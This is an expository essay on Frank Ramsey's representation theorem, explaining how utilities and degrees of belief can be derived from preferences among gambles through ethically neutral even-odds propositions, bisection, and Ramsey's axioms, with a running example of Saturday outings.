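# Ramsey's representation theorem: deriving utility and belief from preferences under uncertainty

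## What Ramsey wanted to measure, and why bets for money would not do

Ramsey's representation theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose when they are unsure of the outcome. It concerns how strongly a person desires various things and how confident she is that various propositions are true. Nobody can observe either directly, but Frank Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, sketched a way to work out both from her preferences among gambles. If those preferences meet certain conditions, we can assign numbers to her desires and beliefs so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher average desirability, with each possible result weighted by her confidence that it will happen. Ramsey stated the conditions but left most of the proof undone. He thought more detail would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result that holds only to two.

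Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, came to the subject through a dispute with the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose *Treatise on Probability* (1921) treats probability as an objective logical relation between propositions. On Keynes's view, anyone who knows the premise ought to believe the conclusion to the degree given by this relation. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any such relations, and suspected that other people could not either, since they agree so little about them. He criticised the theory in a 1922 review, while still an undergraduate, and at length in the 1926 essay, part of which he read to the Moral Sciences Club in Cambridge (Gerrard 2023, *Ramsey and Keynes revisited*). He died in January 1930, aged twenty-six, without publishing the essay, and his friend Richard Braithwaite included it in a collection that came out in 1931 (Stanford Encyclopedia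 of Philosophy, *Frank Ramsey*, 2019). Its first readers were unenthusiastic. Bertrand Russell found it less penetrating than Ramsey's work on logic, according to Zappia's *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* (2026). Keynes wrote "So far I yield to Ramsey", and scholars still disagree about how much he conceded. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built their own theory of utility in the 1940s without mentioning Ramsey. Recognition came only in the 1950s, from Kenneth Arrow, Jacob Marschak and above all Leonard Savage. Mellor (1983) attributes the delay among philosophers to Wittgenstein's dominance in Cambridge and Ramsey's modesty.

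### Outings, gambles and numbers

Suppose a woman has five ways to spend a free Saturday. She would most like to go to the mountains (M), then to the seaside (S), then into the city (C), then to sit in the garden (G), and least of all to stay at home (H). She *prefers* M to S if she would choose M over S, and she is *indifferent* between two options if she would be equally willing to take either. Each of the five is an *outcome*, a way things could turn out, specified in every respect she cares about. If she cares about the weather or the company, M must specify them too. Ramsey's outcomes specify everything, so his agent chooses between whole courses of the world.

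Most real choices have uncertain outcomes. If she packs her boots and walks to the station, she gets the mountains (M) if the early train runs and a day at home (H) if it does not. Where R is the proposition that the early train runs, she has chosen a *gamble*, written (M if R; H if not). Ramsey thought that people gamble in this sense all their lives, and he gave going to catch a train as an example.

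Her *utility* for an outcome, written des, is a number for how strongly she desires it. For the five outings let the numbers be 1 for M, 0.75 for S, 0.5 for C, 0.25 for G and 0 for H. Her *degree of belief* in a proposition, written bel, is a number from 0 to 1 for how confident she is that it is true. Say that bel(R) is 0.6. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of the utilities it may yield, each weighted by her degree of belief that it will:

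0.6 × des(M) + 0.4 × des(H) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

If she goes by expected utility, she will choose the walk to the station over the city (0.5), and the seaside (0.75) over the walk to the station.

All this takes the numbers for granted, which the ordinalists, a school of early twentieth-century economists that included Vilfredo Pareto, thought was unjustified. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates their argument with tea, coffee and milk, but it applies equally to the outings. If the woman is offered sure outcomes two at a time, her choices will reveal the order of her preferences, with M above S, S above C, and so on down to H. But numbering the outings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from H up to M fits all those choices just as well as numbering them 1, 2, 3, 50, 1000.

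The two lists can lead to different choices when one of the options is a gamble. Say she can either go to the city for sure or let a fair coin decide between the seaside and home. On the first list, the gamble averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the city is worth 3, so she should go to the city. On the second, the gamble averages (50 + 1)/2 = 25.5 and the city is still worth 3, so she should toss the coin. If nothing about her makes one list more correct than the other, the advice to maximise expected utility is empty. Ramsey wrote that someone with "the power of the Almighty" could offer a person every possible course of the world and learn her complete ranking of them, but it would still mean nothing to say that the difference in value between two of them equals the difference between two others.

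The expected-utility rule requires only that we can tell when differences in utility are equal. Temperature scales let us compare differences in this way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, and 20 Celsius is 68 Fahrenheit, so the second temperature is "twice" the first only on the Celsius scale. But the rise from 20 to 40 Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20 on both scales (in Fahrenheit, 36 degrees against 18). A scale like this, whose zero and unit can be chosen freely but whose ratios of differences are fixed, is an *interval scale*. Utility on an interval scale is enough for choosing between gambles. If we multiply every utility by the same positive number k and add the same number c, the expected utility of every gamble goes from E to kE + c, because the weights add up to 1, so the ranking doesn't change. With k = 20 and c = 10, the utilities of the outings become 30, 25,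 20, 15 and 10, and the walk to the station has an expected utility of 22, which is still between the city and the seaside.

So the ordinalist can fairly ask which facts about the woman make C lie exactly halfway between H and M. The usual form of answer is a *representation theorem*, a proof that any preferences meeting certain axioms can be described by numerical functions of a stated form. The theorem normally has a second part that shows how much freedom remains in choosing the numbers.

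A very simple representation theorem covers the sure outings. Suppose that of any two options on a finite list, a person either prefers one or is indifferent, and that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C. We can then assign each option a number by counting the options on the list, itself included, that she does not prefer to it. She prefers one option to another exactly when its number is higher. For the outings, this gives the numbers 1 to 5, but any other numbers in the same order would do, including the list with 1000. Ramsey's theorem also uses preferences among gambles, which narrow the choice of numbers a great deal. As Armendt (2003) explains in *Frank Plumpton Ramsey*, it gives two non-arbitrary measures, one of value and one that obeys the laws of probability. The utilities are fixed except for their zero and unit,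 and the degrees of belief are fixed completely.

### Belief as a basis of action

Ramsey was more interested in measuring belief than utility. Keynes had discussed how far it is rational to believe a proposition on given evidence. Ramsey objected that being told to believe something to degree two-thirds is no help unless one knows what such a belief would be. Three points on the scale are easy to define, with 1 for full belief, 0 for full belief in the opposite, and one half for equal belief in both. It is harder to say what makes a belief two-thirds of certainty rather than three-quarters. Ramsey drew a comparison with Mohs's scale of hardness, which gives diamond a 10 and the next hardest mineral a 9 only to show their order. Numbers for length mean more than order, because two rods laid end to end have a length that is the sum of the two. Measuring belief required a procedure that would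 likewise give the numbers a meaning beyond order.

One candidate for degree of belief was the strength of a feeling of conviction. Ramsey thought this plainly false to experience, since people often feel nothing about the beliefs they hold most firmly, such as the belief that the floor will support them. He also supposed that the only unit for a feeling is the smallest difference a person can notice. He saw no reason to expect as many noticeable steps between one-third and one-half as between two-thirds and five-sixths, although the two intervals are equal as probabilities.

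Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, argues that Ramsey was too quick to dismiss measuring the intensity of feelings. Norbert Wiener had published a theory of measurement by just noticeable differences in 1921, mathematically more advanced than anything in Ramsey's essay, and others later built a theory of subjective probability with thresholds. Suppes has a point about the units, but his criticism doesn't answer Ramsey's other argument, which seems stronger. If firm beliefs often come with no feeling at all, even a perfect measure of feeling would not measure strength of belief.

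Ramsey measured the strength of a belief by the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, rather than by feeling. He meant this as a disposition. Arsenic is a poison even if nobody ever swallows it, and a belief that the earth is round can be very strong in somebody who hardly ever thinks about it, because it would guide her whenever it was relevant. He accepted that such a quantity is hypothetical, just as physicists measure the electric intensity at a point by the force that *would* act on a unit charge placed there. Suppes accepts the role of belief in action but is uneasy about stopping there, because if we know beliefs only by their effects, we have not yet found out what they are.

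### The trouble with money

The established way to measure a person's readiness to act was to propose a bet and find the worst odds she would take. If the least favourable bet she will accept on R loses her £3 if R is false and wins her £1 if R is true, her degree of belief in R is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. In general, for a loss of a against a gain of b, it is a/(a + b). Ramsey called the method "fundamentally sound" but thought it too narrow and bound to be inexact.

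The first source of error is that an extra pound matters less to a person the more pounds she has. Suppose someone has £100, her utility for money is the square root of what she owns, and she believes R to degree one half. She will risk £19 only if she stands to win at least £21, since the square roots of 81 and 121 are 9 and 11, which average to the 10 she has already. The formula then puts her belief at 19/40, or 0.475. If the possible loss is £36, she needs a gain of £44, and the formula gives 0.45. If the possible loss is £64, she needs a gain of £96, and the formula gives 0.4, although her opinion about the train has not changed. Small stakes reduce this error, as Ramsey noted, but they introduce another, because people can't be bothered with trivial sums.

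Some people also enjoy betting and others hate it, so their odds will reflect that as well as their opinions. Ramsey likened the problem to separating two forces that act together. Zappia reports that the economists William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall had refused to extend utility theory to risky choices for much the same reason, as they saw no way to separate the pleasure of gambling from the value of the prizes. Finally, the offer of a bet may change the belief. If a stranger on the platform offers generous odds that the train will run, the woman may well wonder what he has heard. Ramsey compared this to a test charge that disturbs the electric field it is there to measure.

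Ramsey kept the bet but replaced the money prizes with whole outcomes, which include everything the agent cares about. This deals with the declining value of money. It does less for the other two complaints, because someone who dislikes suspense will dislike it whatever is at stake. Ramsey's basic comparisons help with this because they are between two gambles that involve the same suspense.

### One choice, two unknowns

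To get from choices to numbers, Ramsey needed an assumption about how people choose. He borrowed a psychological theory that he described as discarded, which holds that people act in the way they think most likely to realise the objects of their desires. These desires may be for anything, including other people's happiness. To cover uncertain beliefs, he made the theory precise by adopting as a "law of psychology" the rule that a person's behaviour is governed by mathematical expectation, or expected utility. Whether people ought to choose this way is a separate question. Ramsey claimed only that the assumption was "a useful approximation to the truth", and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which can still be used profitably "even though it is known to be false".

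Ramsey criticized the paper more harshly in a 1929 note, writing that its defect was that it treated partial belief as a psychological phenomenon for a psychologist to define and measure. Russell took this as a sign that Ramsey had turned against the theory, but Zappia observes that the note does not make clear what, if anything, Ramsey was taking back.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a good case that we can assume the expected-utility rule in order to find the utilities, even though this may look like cheating. It argues that we are running the same rule backwards, and that every measurement of something hidden relies on an assumption about how it affects something visible. A mercury thermometer, for example, relies on mercury expanding with heat.

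The real obstacle is that two hidden things affect the one visible choice. Ramsey's first illustration has a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, without being sure, that he is on the right road. He sees someone across the fields and could walk over to ask. Let r be the value of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, f(x) the cost of a detour of x yards, and p his degree of belief that he is right already. If he does not ask, his expectation is pr + (1 − p)w. If he asks, he is sure to arrive, and gets r − f(x). At the greatest distance d he would be willing to walk, the two are equal, and so

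p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

If the right destination is worth 10 units more to the traveller than the wrong one, and the longest detour he will accept has a disutility of 2 units, then his confidence p is 0.8. If the right destination is worth only 4 units more, the same detour implies a p of 0.5. An observer can therefore infer his confidence from the detour only if they already know how much he cares about reaching the right destination.

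The Saturday outings have the same structure. Suppose the woman's tastes and beliefs are unknown, and all anyone can see is that she is indifferent between the city for sure and (M if R; H if not). On Ramsey's assumption,

des(C) = bel(R) × des(M) + (1 − bel(R)) × des(H).

We can choose the zero and the unit freely, so we can set des(M) = 1 and des(H) = 0. This leaves des(C) = bel(R), a single equation with two unknowns. It holds for a woman who is lukewarm about the city (0.3) and doubtful about the train (0.3), and also for one who loves the city (0.8) and trusts the train (0.8). More comparisons of this type do not help much, because each new outcome or proposition adds another unknown.

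Anyone who knew an agent's utilities could work out their probabilities, and vice versa. The betting method starts with utilities, treating money as if it measured them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would later start with probabilities, using lotteries with known chances. Ramsey took neither as given, so he needed a belief whose strength he could identify from the agent's preferences before measuring any utilities. He chose the case where a person thinks a proposition is exactly as likely to be true as false.

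## How an even-odds proposition measures utility

Ramsey rarely explained his steps, so later philosophers have had to reconstruct much of his reasoning. In both *Ramsey’s Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) and *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality* (Elliott, 2017), the observer first finds a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half. The observer uses that proposition to identify equal differences in utility, then uses those differences to assign numbers to the outcomes. Finally, the observer works out the agent's degrees of belief in other propositions from these utilities.

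### The exchange test

Suppose somebody has tossed a coin in the next room, and let P be the proposition that it landed heads. The woman with the free Saturday prefers the mountains (M) to staying at home (H). We offer her a choice between two gambles, (M if P; H if not) and (H if P; M if not). She will prefer the gamble that gives her the mountains on the outcome she thinks more likely. If she doesn't mind which gamble she gets, she must think heads and tails equally likely.

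The general argument takes two lines. Let a and b be outcomes such that she prefers a to b, and suppose she is indifferent between (a if P; b if not) and (b if P; a if not). By the expected-utility rule,

bel(P) × des(a) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(b) = bel(P) × des(b) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(a),

and if we collect the terms on one side,

(2 × bel(P) − 1) × (des(a) − des(b)) = 0.

She prefers a to b, so des(a) − des(b) is not zero. Therefore 2 × bel(P) − 1 must be zero, and bel(P) is 1/2. A proposition that passes this test is called a *half-probability proposition*.

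The argument requires her to prefer a to b, because someone who likes them equally will not mind exchanging them, whatever she thinks about the coin. But it doesn't matter how strongly she prefers a, which is why Ramsey could start from one half and not from some other degree of belief. If she believed a proposition to degree two-thirds, she would be indifferent between gambles on it only when the stakes were in a certain unequal proportion, and nobody could recognise that proportion without already knowing her utilities.

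The coin does not have to be fair either, since only the woman's own opinion of it matters. If she suspects the coin is biased, she will prefer one gamble to the other, and the observer will have to try another proposition.

The derivation assumes that her degrees of belief in P and in not-P add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* make explicit. Without that assumption, her indifference shows only that she believes P and not-P equally. The assumption seems minor, since Ramsey had already defined a belief of one half as equal belief in a proposition and its opposite. He also wrote that he was assuming, by an axiom, that a proposition that passes the test with one pair of outcomes passes it with every pair, but Elliott points out that no such axiom appears in Ramsey's list.

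### Why the proposition must not matter in itself

The test works for the coin because the woman does not care how it landed, except for the prizes. Suppose we replace the coin with W, the proposition that it rains on Saturday, and M no longer specifies the weather. A dry day in the mountains has a utility of 1 for her, a wet one 0.5, and a day at home 0 in any weather. Her expected utility for (M if W; H if not) is then 0.5 × bel(W), because she gets the mountains only if it rains. For (H if W; M if not) it is 1 − bel(W), because she gets them only if it is dry. She is indifferent between the two when bel(W) is 2/3. An observer who saw her indifference and applied the exchange test would conclude that she thought rain as likely as not, when she actually thinks it twice as likely as a dry day.

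To see where the derivation breaks down, we have to write the utilities out in full. If P is true, the gamble (a if P; b if not) gives her a together with the truth of P, and if P is false it gives her b together with the falsity of P. So the indifference really means that

bel(P) × des(a and P) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(b and not-P) = bel(P) × des(b and P) + (1 − bel(P)) × des(a and not-P).

There are now four utilities where there used to be two, and they no longer cancel. The most we can get is

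bel(P) × [des(a and P) − des(b and P)] = (1 − bel(P)) × [des(a and not-P) − des(b and not-P)].

So bel(P) is 1/2 only if a is better than b by the same amount whether P is true or false. For the mountains and home, the difference is 0.5 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry.

Elliott calls the version of the rule that ignores this complication "naïve expected utility theory." In his example, a gamble gives the agent a puppy or a kitten, depending on whether puppies spread disease but kittens do not. The naïve theory implies that someone who likes puppies and kittens equally would be indifferent to swapping the two outcomes, but she would rather have the kitten if puppies are the ones that spread disease.

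Ramsey dealt with the problem by restricting the test to propositions whose truth or falsity doesn't matter to the agent in itself. He called them *ethically neutral*, though the term has nothing to do with morality. We can call P ethically neutral for an agent if, for every outcome a that leaves P open, she is indifferent between a, (a and P) and (a and not-P). Then des(a and P) and des(a and not-P) both equal des(a), and des(b and P) and des(b and not-P) both equal des(b), so the four utilities reduce to two again.

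The exchange test doesn't strictly require P to be neutral. If P gave the woman the same small pleasure whatever else happened, the difference between a and b would be the same whether or not P was true. But an observer could check for that only by comparing differences in utility, which they don't yet know how to do. They can check neutrality with plain preferences, by asking whether she would rather have the mountains with the coin heads up or the mountains with the coin tails up.

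The definition also requires a change to Ramsey's outcomes. He had described them as whole courses of the world, which would include how the coin landed. If M included heads and the coin landed tails, (H if P; M if not) would have to give her a day on which it landed heads. Ramsey therefore added in a footnote that the outcomes in the test "must be supposed so far undefined as to be compatible with both" P and not-P. Bradley makes the change look less awkward by treating outcomes as propositions that specify everything the agent cares about, so they can leave open how the coin landed if she does not care about it.

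She will care about the coin once she has a gamble that depends on it, so Bradley requires neutrality only with respect to ordinary propositions, not gambles. Philosophers dispute whether any proposition is perfectly neutral even in this sense, but some come close for most people. Bradley's example is a dust storm on Mars, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests the proposition that the number of stars is even.

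### Comparing differences

Now that the observer has a neutral half-probability proposition P, they can find out whether the step in utility from b up to a is as large as the step from d up to c. They ask the agent to compare (a if P; d if not) with (b if P; c if not). If she is indifferent,

½ × des(a) + ½ × des(d) = ½ × des(b) + ½ × des(c).

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

des(a) − des(b) = des(c) − des(d).

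If she swaps (b if P; c if not) for (a if P; d if not), she gains the difference in utility between a and b if P is true and loses the difference between c and d if P is false. She thinks P is as likely to be true as false, so she will be indifferent to the swap only if the gain equals the loss. In that case, a and b stand in the *equal-difference relation* to c and d.

Suppose the woman with the free Saturday is indifferent between (M if P; H if not) and (S if P; G if not), where S is the seaside and G the garden. Then, for her, the mountains are better than the seaside by exactly as much as the garden is better than home.

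Bradley defines the relation a little more broadly, to include unequal steps. If she prefers (a if P; d if not) to (b if P; c if not), then the step from b to a is larger than the step from d to c. For instance, if C is the city and she prefers (S if P; C if not) to (M if P; H if not), then the step from the seaside to the mountains is smaller than the step from home to the city.

Her indifference between (M if P; H if not) and (S if P; G if not) gives us an answer to the ordinalists. On the list 1, 2, 3, 50, 1000, the first gamble averages 500.5 and the second averages 26, so she should strongly prefer the first. She doesn't, so that list is wrong. On the list from 1 to 5, both gambles average 3, which fits her indifference. We can now define two differences in value as equal when she is indifferent between two particular gambles.

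### Building the scale

To turn equal differences into numbers, we give two outcomes any utilities we like, provided that the preferred one gets the higher number. Let M be 1 and H be 0. An outcome is halfway between them if she likes it exactly as much as the gamble (M if P; H if not). For her, that outcome is a day in the city, C. This is a special case of the equal-difference test, because a certain day in the city is the same as (C if P; C if not). Her indifference therefore shows that the step from H to C equals the step from C to M. The gamble between M and H has an expected utility of 0.5, so C gets 0.5.

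The same procedure divides the two halves again:

| Outcome | Gamble she likes exactly as much | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| City (C) | (M if P; H if not) | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |
| Seaside (S) | (M if P; C if not) | (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 |
| Garden (G) | (C if P; H if not) | (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25 |

The outings now form a *standard sequence*, a series of outcomes separated by equal steps in utility, like the marks on a ruler. Four steps of 0.25 each separate home from the mountains.

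We can measure something better than the mountains by using the mountains as the midpoint. Let X be a whole week in the Alps, and suppose the woman is indifferent between M for certain and (X if P; H if not). Half of des(X) must then equal 1, so X gets 2. We can measure something worse than home in the same way, with home as the midpoint. Let D be a Saturday at the dentist's. If she is indifferent between H for certain and (M if P; D if not), then D gets −1.

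We can also extend the scale by copying a known step, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does. Let E be a long weekend in the mountains, and suppose she is indifferent between (H if P; E if not) and (C if P; M if not). Then des(E) is 0.5 + 1 − 0, or 1.5, so E is as far above M as C is above H. The week in the Alps, X, should be another 0.5 above E, which we can check by asking whether she is indifferent between (C if P; X if not) and (M if P; E if not).

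Checks like this are important because they could fail. We placed the city by comparing it with the mountains and home, but it should also be halfway between the seaside and the garden, so she should like it exactly as much as (S if P; G if not). The preferences in the table don't guarantee that she does. If she preferred the city, no set of numbers would fit all her preferences, and the observer would have to conclude that she doesn't choose by expected utility. Ramsey's axioms rule out such conflicts.

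Some outcomes fall between the quarters. Suppose she would like going to a museum more than sitting in the garden, but less than going to the city. We find an outcome at 0.375 and ask whether she prefers it to the museum. Her answer halves the range. Ten bisections of the original scale place the museum within an interval of 1/1024, or about a thousandth.

This requires a great many outcomes. To continue, the observer needs an outcome with a utility of 0.375, and none of the five outings has that utility. Ramsey assumed that there is always an outcome at the midpoint. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, objects that people can have degrees of belief without making such fine distinctions of value. He imagines an agent for whom every outcome is either GOOD or BAD. Ramsey would have to hold that this agent has no degrees of belief or that we cannot find out what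 they are, and Neth thinks both are implausible.

For ordinary people the demand is less severe than it looks, because outcomes can differ in small ways. A day in the city with a slightly worse lunch ranks a little below an ordinary day in the city, and a day in the garden with a good book ranks a little above an ordinary day in the garden. Neth's agent, however, has no outcome that ranks between GOOD and BAD. Because she prefers GOOD to BAD, the exchange test could still pick out the propositions she believes to degree one half, but without an intermediate outcome we couldn't measure a belief of, say, 0.6.

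### Equal steps without even odds

Unlike the exchange test, bisection compares a gamble with a sure outcome, which brings back the problem of suspense. If the woman hates waiting for the result of a toss, she may choose the city over (M if P; H if not) even if the city is exactly halfway in value between the mountains and home.

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, proposed a method, the *tradeoff method*, that has a gamble on both sides. They adapted it from work on choices between options that differ in several respects. To apply it to the outings, take any neutral proposition Q, whether or not the woman thinks it as likely as not, and use the step from home to the garden as a fixed reference. Starting from home, we look for an outcome that makes her indifferent between

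(H if Q; G if not) and (that outcome if Q; H if not).

Suppose it is the city. We then start from the city and look for an outcome that makes her indifferent between

(C if Q; G if not) and (that outcome if Q; H if not).

Suppose it is the mountains. In each case, she has given up the garden for home if Q is false, in return for a step up if Q is true. Both steps up are worth the same sacrifice to her, so they must be equal. In symbols,

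bel(Q) × (des(C) − des(H)) = (1 − bel(Q)) × (des(G) − des(H)) = bel(Q) × (des(M) − des(C)).

If bel(Q) is not zero, it cancels from the two outer expressions, so the city's utility is halfway between those of home and the mountains. Given the utilities we assigned to the outings, she would show this pattern if she believed Q to degree 1/3, but the observer doesn't need to know that. As Blavatskyy notes, the method gives unbiased results even when the probabilities are unknown.

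So we can get a standard sequence with either an even-odds proposition or the tradeoff method. The even-odds proposition is simpler to use, because a single indifference shows that two steps are equal, whereas the tradeoff method needs two indifferences and a reference step. The tradeoff method still needs Q to be neutral, because all its steps up happen when Q is true. If Q affected her enjoyment of the outings, we would be measuring only how much she likes them when Q is true.

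### Changing the zero and the unit

We put M at 1 and H at 0, but another observer could have put the mountains at 80 and home at 40. The woman would still answer the same questions in the same way, so the city would again be halfway, at 60. The seaside would get 70, the garden 50, and the week in the Alps 120. Each new number is 40 times the old one, plus 40.

In general, if des fits her preferences, so does any des′ of the form

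des′ = k × des + m,

where k is a positive number and m is any number at all. Multiplying by k changes the unit, and adding m moves the zero. A negative k would put the outings in the reverse order, and k = 0 would give them all the same utility.

As with temperatures, only ratios of differences stay the same when the scale changes. The difference between the garden and the mountains is three times the difference between home and the garden on both scales (0.75 against 0.25, and 30 against 10). A utility of 0 does not mean that a day at home is worthless to her.

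Because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, we also cannot compare utilities between people. If the woman's brother has a utility of 0.75 for the seaside too, we cannot infer that they like it equally.

The zero and the unit are the only things we can choose. Suppose two observers have each found utilities that fit all her preferences among gambles on P. We can stretch and shift one observer's numbers until they match the other's for the mountains and home. This takes one value of k and one value of m, and k is positive because both observers rank the mountains above home. The numbers must then also match for the city, since both observers have to put it at the average of the mountains and home. The same goes for the seaside, the garden, the week in the Alps, and every other outcome we can reach by bisecting or extending the scale. Any remaining outcome falls between two marks where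 the numbers already match, and we can make those marks as close together as we like, so the numbers must match for that outcome too.

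## The axioms and why they yield a utility scale

When the observer measured the outings, the woman's answers happened to be consistent, and there happened to be an outcome at every point on the scale where the observer needed one. Ramsey's axioms state these conditions as assumptions. Some restrict how an agent's preferences may fit together, and others require that enough outcomes and propositions exist.

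We write a ≻ b if the agent prefers a to b, and a ∼ b if she is indifferent. We write (a, b) ≈ (c, d) if the step from b to a equals the step from d to c. She shows that the steps are equal by being indifferent between (a if P; d if not) and (b if P; c if not), where P is a neutral proposition with probability one half. Ramsey groups all outcomes the agent likes equally into a single *value*, which we can picture as one mark on the scale. The table follows Elliott's restatement of the eight axioms, with a name added to each.

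| Axiom | Statement |
|---|---|
| 1. Neutral proposition | There is at least one ethically neutral half-probability proposition. |
| 2. Interchange and order | If P and Q are two such propositions and (a if P; d if not) ∼ (b if P; c if not), then (a if Q; d if not) ∼ (b if Q; c if not). Also, if (a, b) ≈ (c, d), then a ≻ b exactly when c ≻ d, and a ∼ b exactly when c ∼ d. |
| 3. Transitive indifference | For any outcomes or gambles A, B and C, if A ∼ B and B ∼ C, then A ∼ C. |
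| 4. Transitive differences | If (a, b) ≈ (c, d) and (c, d) ≈ (e, f), then (a, b) ≈ (e, f). |
| 5. Fourth outcome | For any a, b and c, there is exactly one value x such that (a, x) ≈ (b, c). |
| 6. Midpoint | For any a and b, there is exactly one value x such that (a, x) ≈ (x, b). |
| 7. Continuity | "Any progression has a limit (ordinal)." |
| 8. Archimedean axiom | Ramsey gives only the name. |

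### How the answers must fit together

Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies axioms 2, 3 and 4. For such a person, (a, b) ≈ (c, d) means that des(a) − des(b) = des(c) − des(d), and equality between numbers has all the properties that these axioms require. So if someone's preferences violate one of these axioms, no utilities fit those preferences. We can call these three axioms *consistency axioms*.

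Suppose the woman thinks a coin is as likely to land heads as tails, and a die as likely to show an even number as an odd one. When the coin decides, she is indifferent between (M if heads; H if tails) and (S if heads; G if tails). When the die decides, she prefers the gamble on M and H. An observer who used the coin would conclude that she values the mountains over the seaside by as much as she values the garden over home, while one who used the die would conclude that the first difference is larger. These preferences violate the interchange half of axiom 2.

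She would break the other half if she were indifferent between (M if heads; G if tails) and (S if heads; H if tails). According to the definition, the step up from the seaside to the mountains would then equal the step *down* from the garden to home. She would also be passing up an improvement, because the first gamble gives her a better day however the coin lands.

People can easily break axiom 3 when differences are too small to notice. The woman may like a long lunch in the city but not notice if it is a minute shorter. She is then indifferent between 120 minutes and 119, between 119 and 118, and so on down to none. By transitivity she should be indifferent between a two-hour lunch and no lunch, but she isn't. Ramsey knew of this difficulty from physics. If "equal" means that nobody can sense a difference, two things equal to a third need not be equal to each other, so physicists have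 to treat equality as a "fictitious or hypothetical relation". He thought psychologists could do the same. That seems fair as long as the observer measures in steps much larger than the smallest difference the woman notices.

Someone who dislikes suspense will violate axiom 4, which says that equality of differences is transitive. Suppose the woman dislikes suspense but otherwise goes by the utilities we gave her. She is indifferent between (M if P; G if not) and (C if P; S if not), so the step from the city to the mountains equals the step from the garden to the seaside. She is also indifferent between (S if P; H if not) and (G if P; C if not), so the step from the garden to the seaside equals the step from home to the city. By axiom 4, the step from the city to the mountains must then equal the step from home to the city, and she should be indifferent between (M if P; H if not) and (C if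 P; C if not). But she prefers the second, because it guarantees a day in the city and so involves no suspense. Bradley sees no justification for axiom 4 except that it makes talk of differences in value meaningful, which is enough for someone who wants to know when measurement is possible.

### What must exist

The axioms on the neutral proposition, the fourth outcome and the midpoint are *structural axioms*, meaning that they require certain propositions or outcomes to exist. A person can break a structural axiom and still maximise expected utility. For example, if the five outings were the only outcomes the woman could think of, she would break the midpoint axiom, because none of them is halfway in value between the seaside and the mountains. She would also break the fourth-outcome axiom, because none is as far above the mountains as the mountains are above the seaside.

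Everything else depends on there being a neutral proposition. Elliott points out that without one, the relation ≈ has no content, and the axioms stated in terms of it become false or trivial.

The fourth-outcome axiom lets us copy any step to any place on the scale. If we copy the step from home to the mountains so that it starts at the mountains, we get an outcome with a utility of 2. Copying it again gives 3, and we can continue without end in either direction. The axiom therefore fails for anyone who can conceive of a best or worst possible life.

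The midpoint axiom implies that there are infinitely many outcomes between any two that differ in value. Suppose a ≻ b, and let x be their midpoint, so that (a, x) ≈ (x, b). If x were as good as a, axiom 2 would make b as good as x, and so as good as a. If x were better than a, b would have to be better than x, and so better than a. Both contradict a ≻ b, so x lies strictly between a and b. The exchange test already requires the agent to prefer one outcome to another. If a finite list contained all her outcomes, some two neighbours in her ranking would differ in value with nothing between them, so the list would be missing their midpoint.

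Axioms 5 and 6 require "exactly one" suitable value x, which combines a structural condition, that at least one exists, with a consistency condition, that at most one does. The second is a matter of consistency because expected utility determines the utility of x. It must be des(a) − des(b) + des(c) in axiom 5 and the average of des(a) and des(b) in axiom 6.

### What Ramsey left out

Ramsey does not spell out the Archimedean axiom, but its purpose is easy to guess from other theories of measurement. It excludes any outcome that is infinitely better or worse than another. Suppose we keep repeating the step in value from home to the garden, to get an endless series of better holidays. If the woman prefers her sister's recovery from an illness to every holiday in the series, no finite utility is high enough for the recovery. Elliott suggests reading the axiom as requiring that any standard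 sequence within fixed bounds be finite. Real-valued utilities always satisfy this, so the axiom belongs with the consistency conditions. However, no finite number of questions could reveal that somebody violates it. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, likewise say that the matching condition for quantities such as length and mass cannot be tested directly.

The continuity axiom is harder to interpret. A progression is an endless series with a first member, a second, and so on. Taken literally, the axiom conflicts with the fourth-outcome axiom, which provides outcomes with utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. Presumably Ramsey meant progressions that stay below some outcome. In that case the axiom adds the outcomes that bisection can't reach. For example, the utilities 0.25, 0.3125, 0.328125 and so on, where each increase is a quarter of the one before, approach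 1/3, but no finite number of bisections reaches it. Ramsey claimed that his axioms match values one to one with the real numbers, so he needed an outcome with utility 1/3.

On this reading, Ramsey did not also need the Archimedean axiom. If an endless series of equal steps upwards stayed below some outcome, the series would have a limit. Some member of the series would have to lie above the point one step below that limit, and the next member would then lie above the limit itself, which is impossible. The German mathematician Otto Hölder showed in 1900 that continuity implies the Archimedean axiom. Elliott mentions another guess, that Ramsey meant that for every gamble there is an outcome the agent likes exactly as much. Ramsey relies on that assumption later, when he measures belief.

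Ramsey also left out the axiom he had announced about the exchange test, which says that a proposition that passes the test with one pair of outcomes passes it with every pair. The woman would violate this axiom if she didn't mind swapping the mountains and home on a coin toss, but preferred (S if heads; G if tails) to (G if heads; S if tails).

The missing axiom has a short derivation from the eight on the list, provided that not-P counts as a neutral half-probability proposition whenever P does, although Elliott doubts that it follows from them. In the shorthand, passing the exchange test with a and b means that (a, b) ≈ (a, b), so the missing axiom requires every step to equal itself. For any step (a, b) and any outcome c, the fourth-outcome axiom guarantees an x such that (c, x) ≈ (a, b). Interchanging P and not-P, as axiom 2 allows, gives (a, b) ≈ (c, x). Since equal difference is transitive,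 (a, b) ≈ (a, b).

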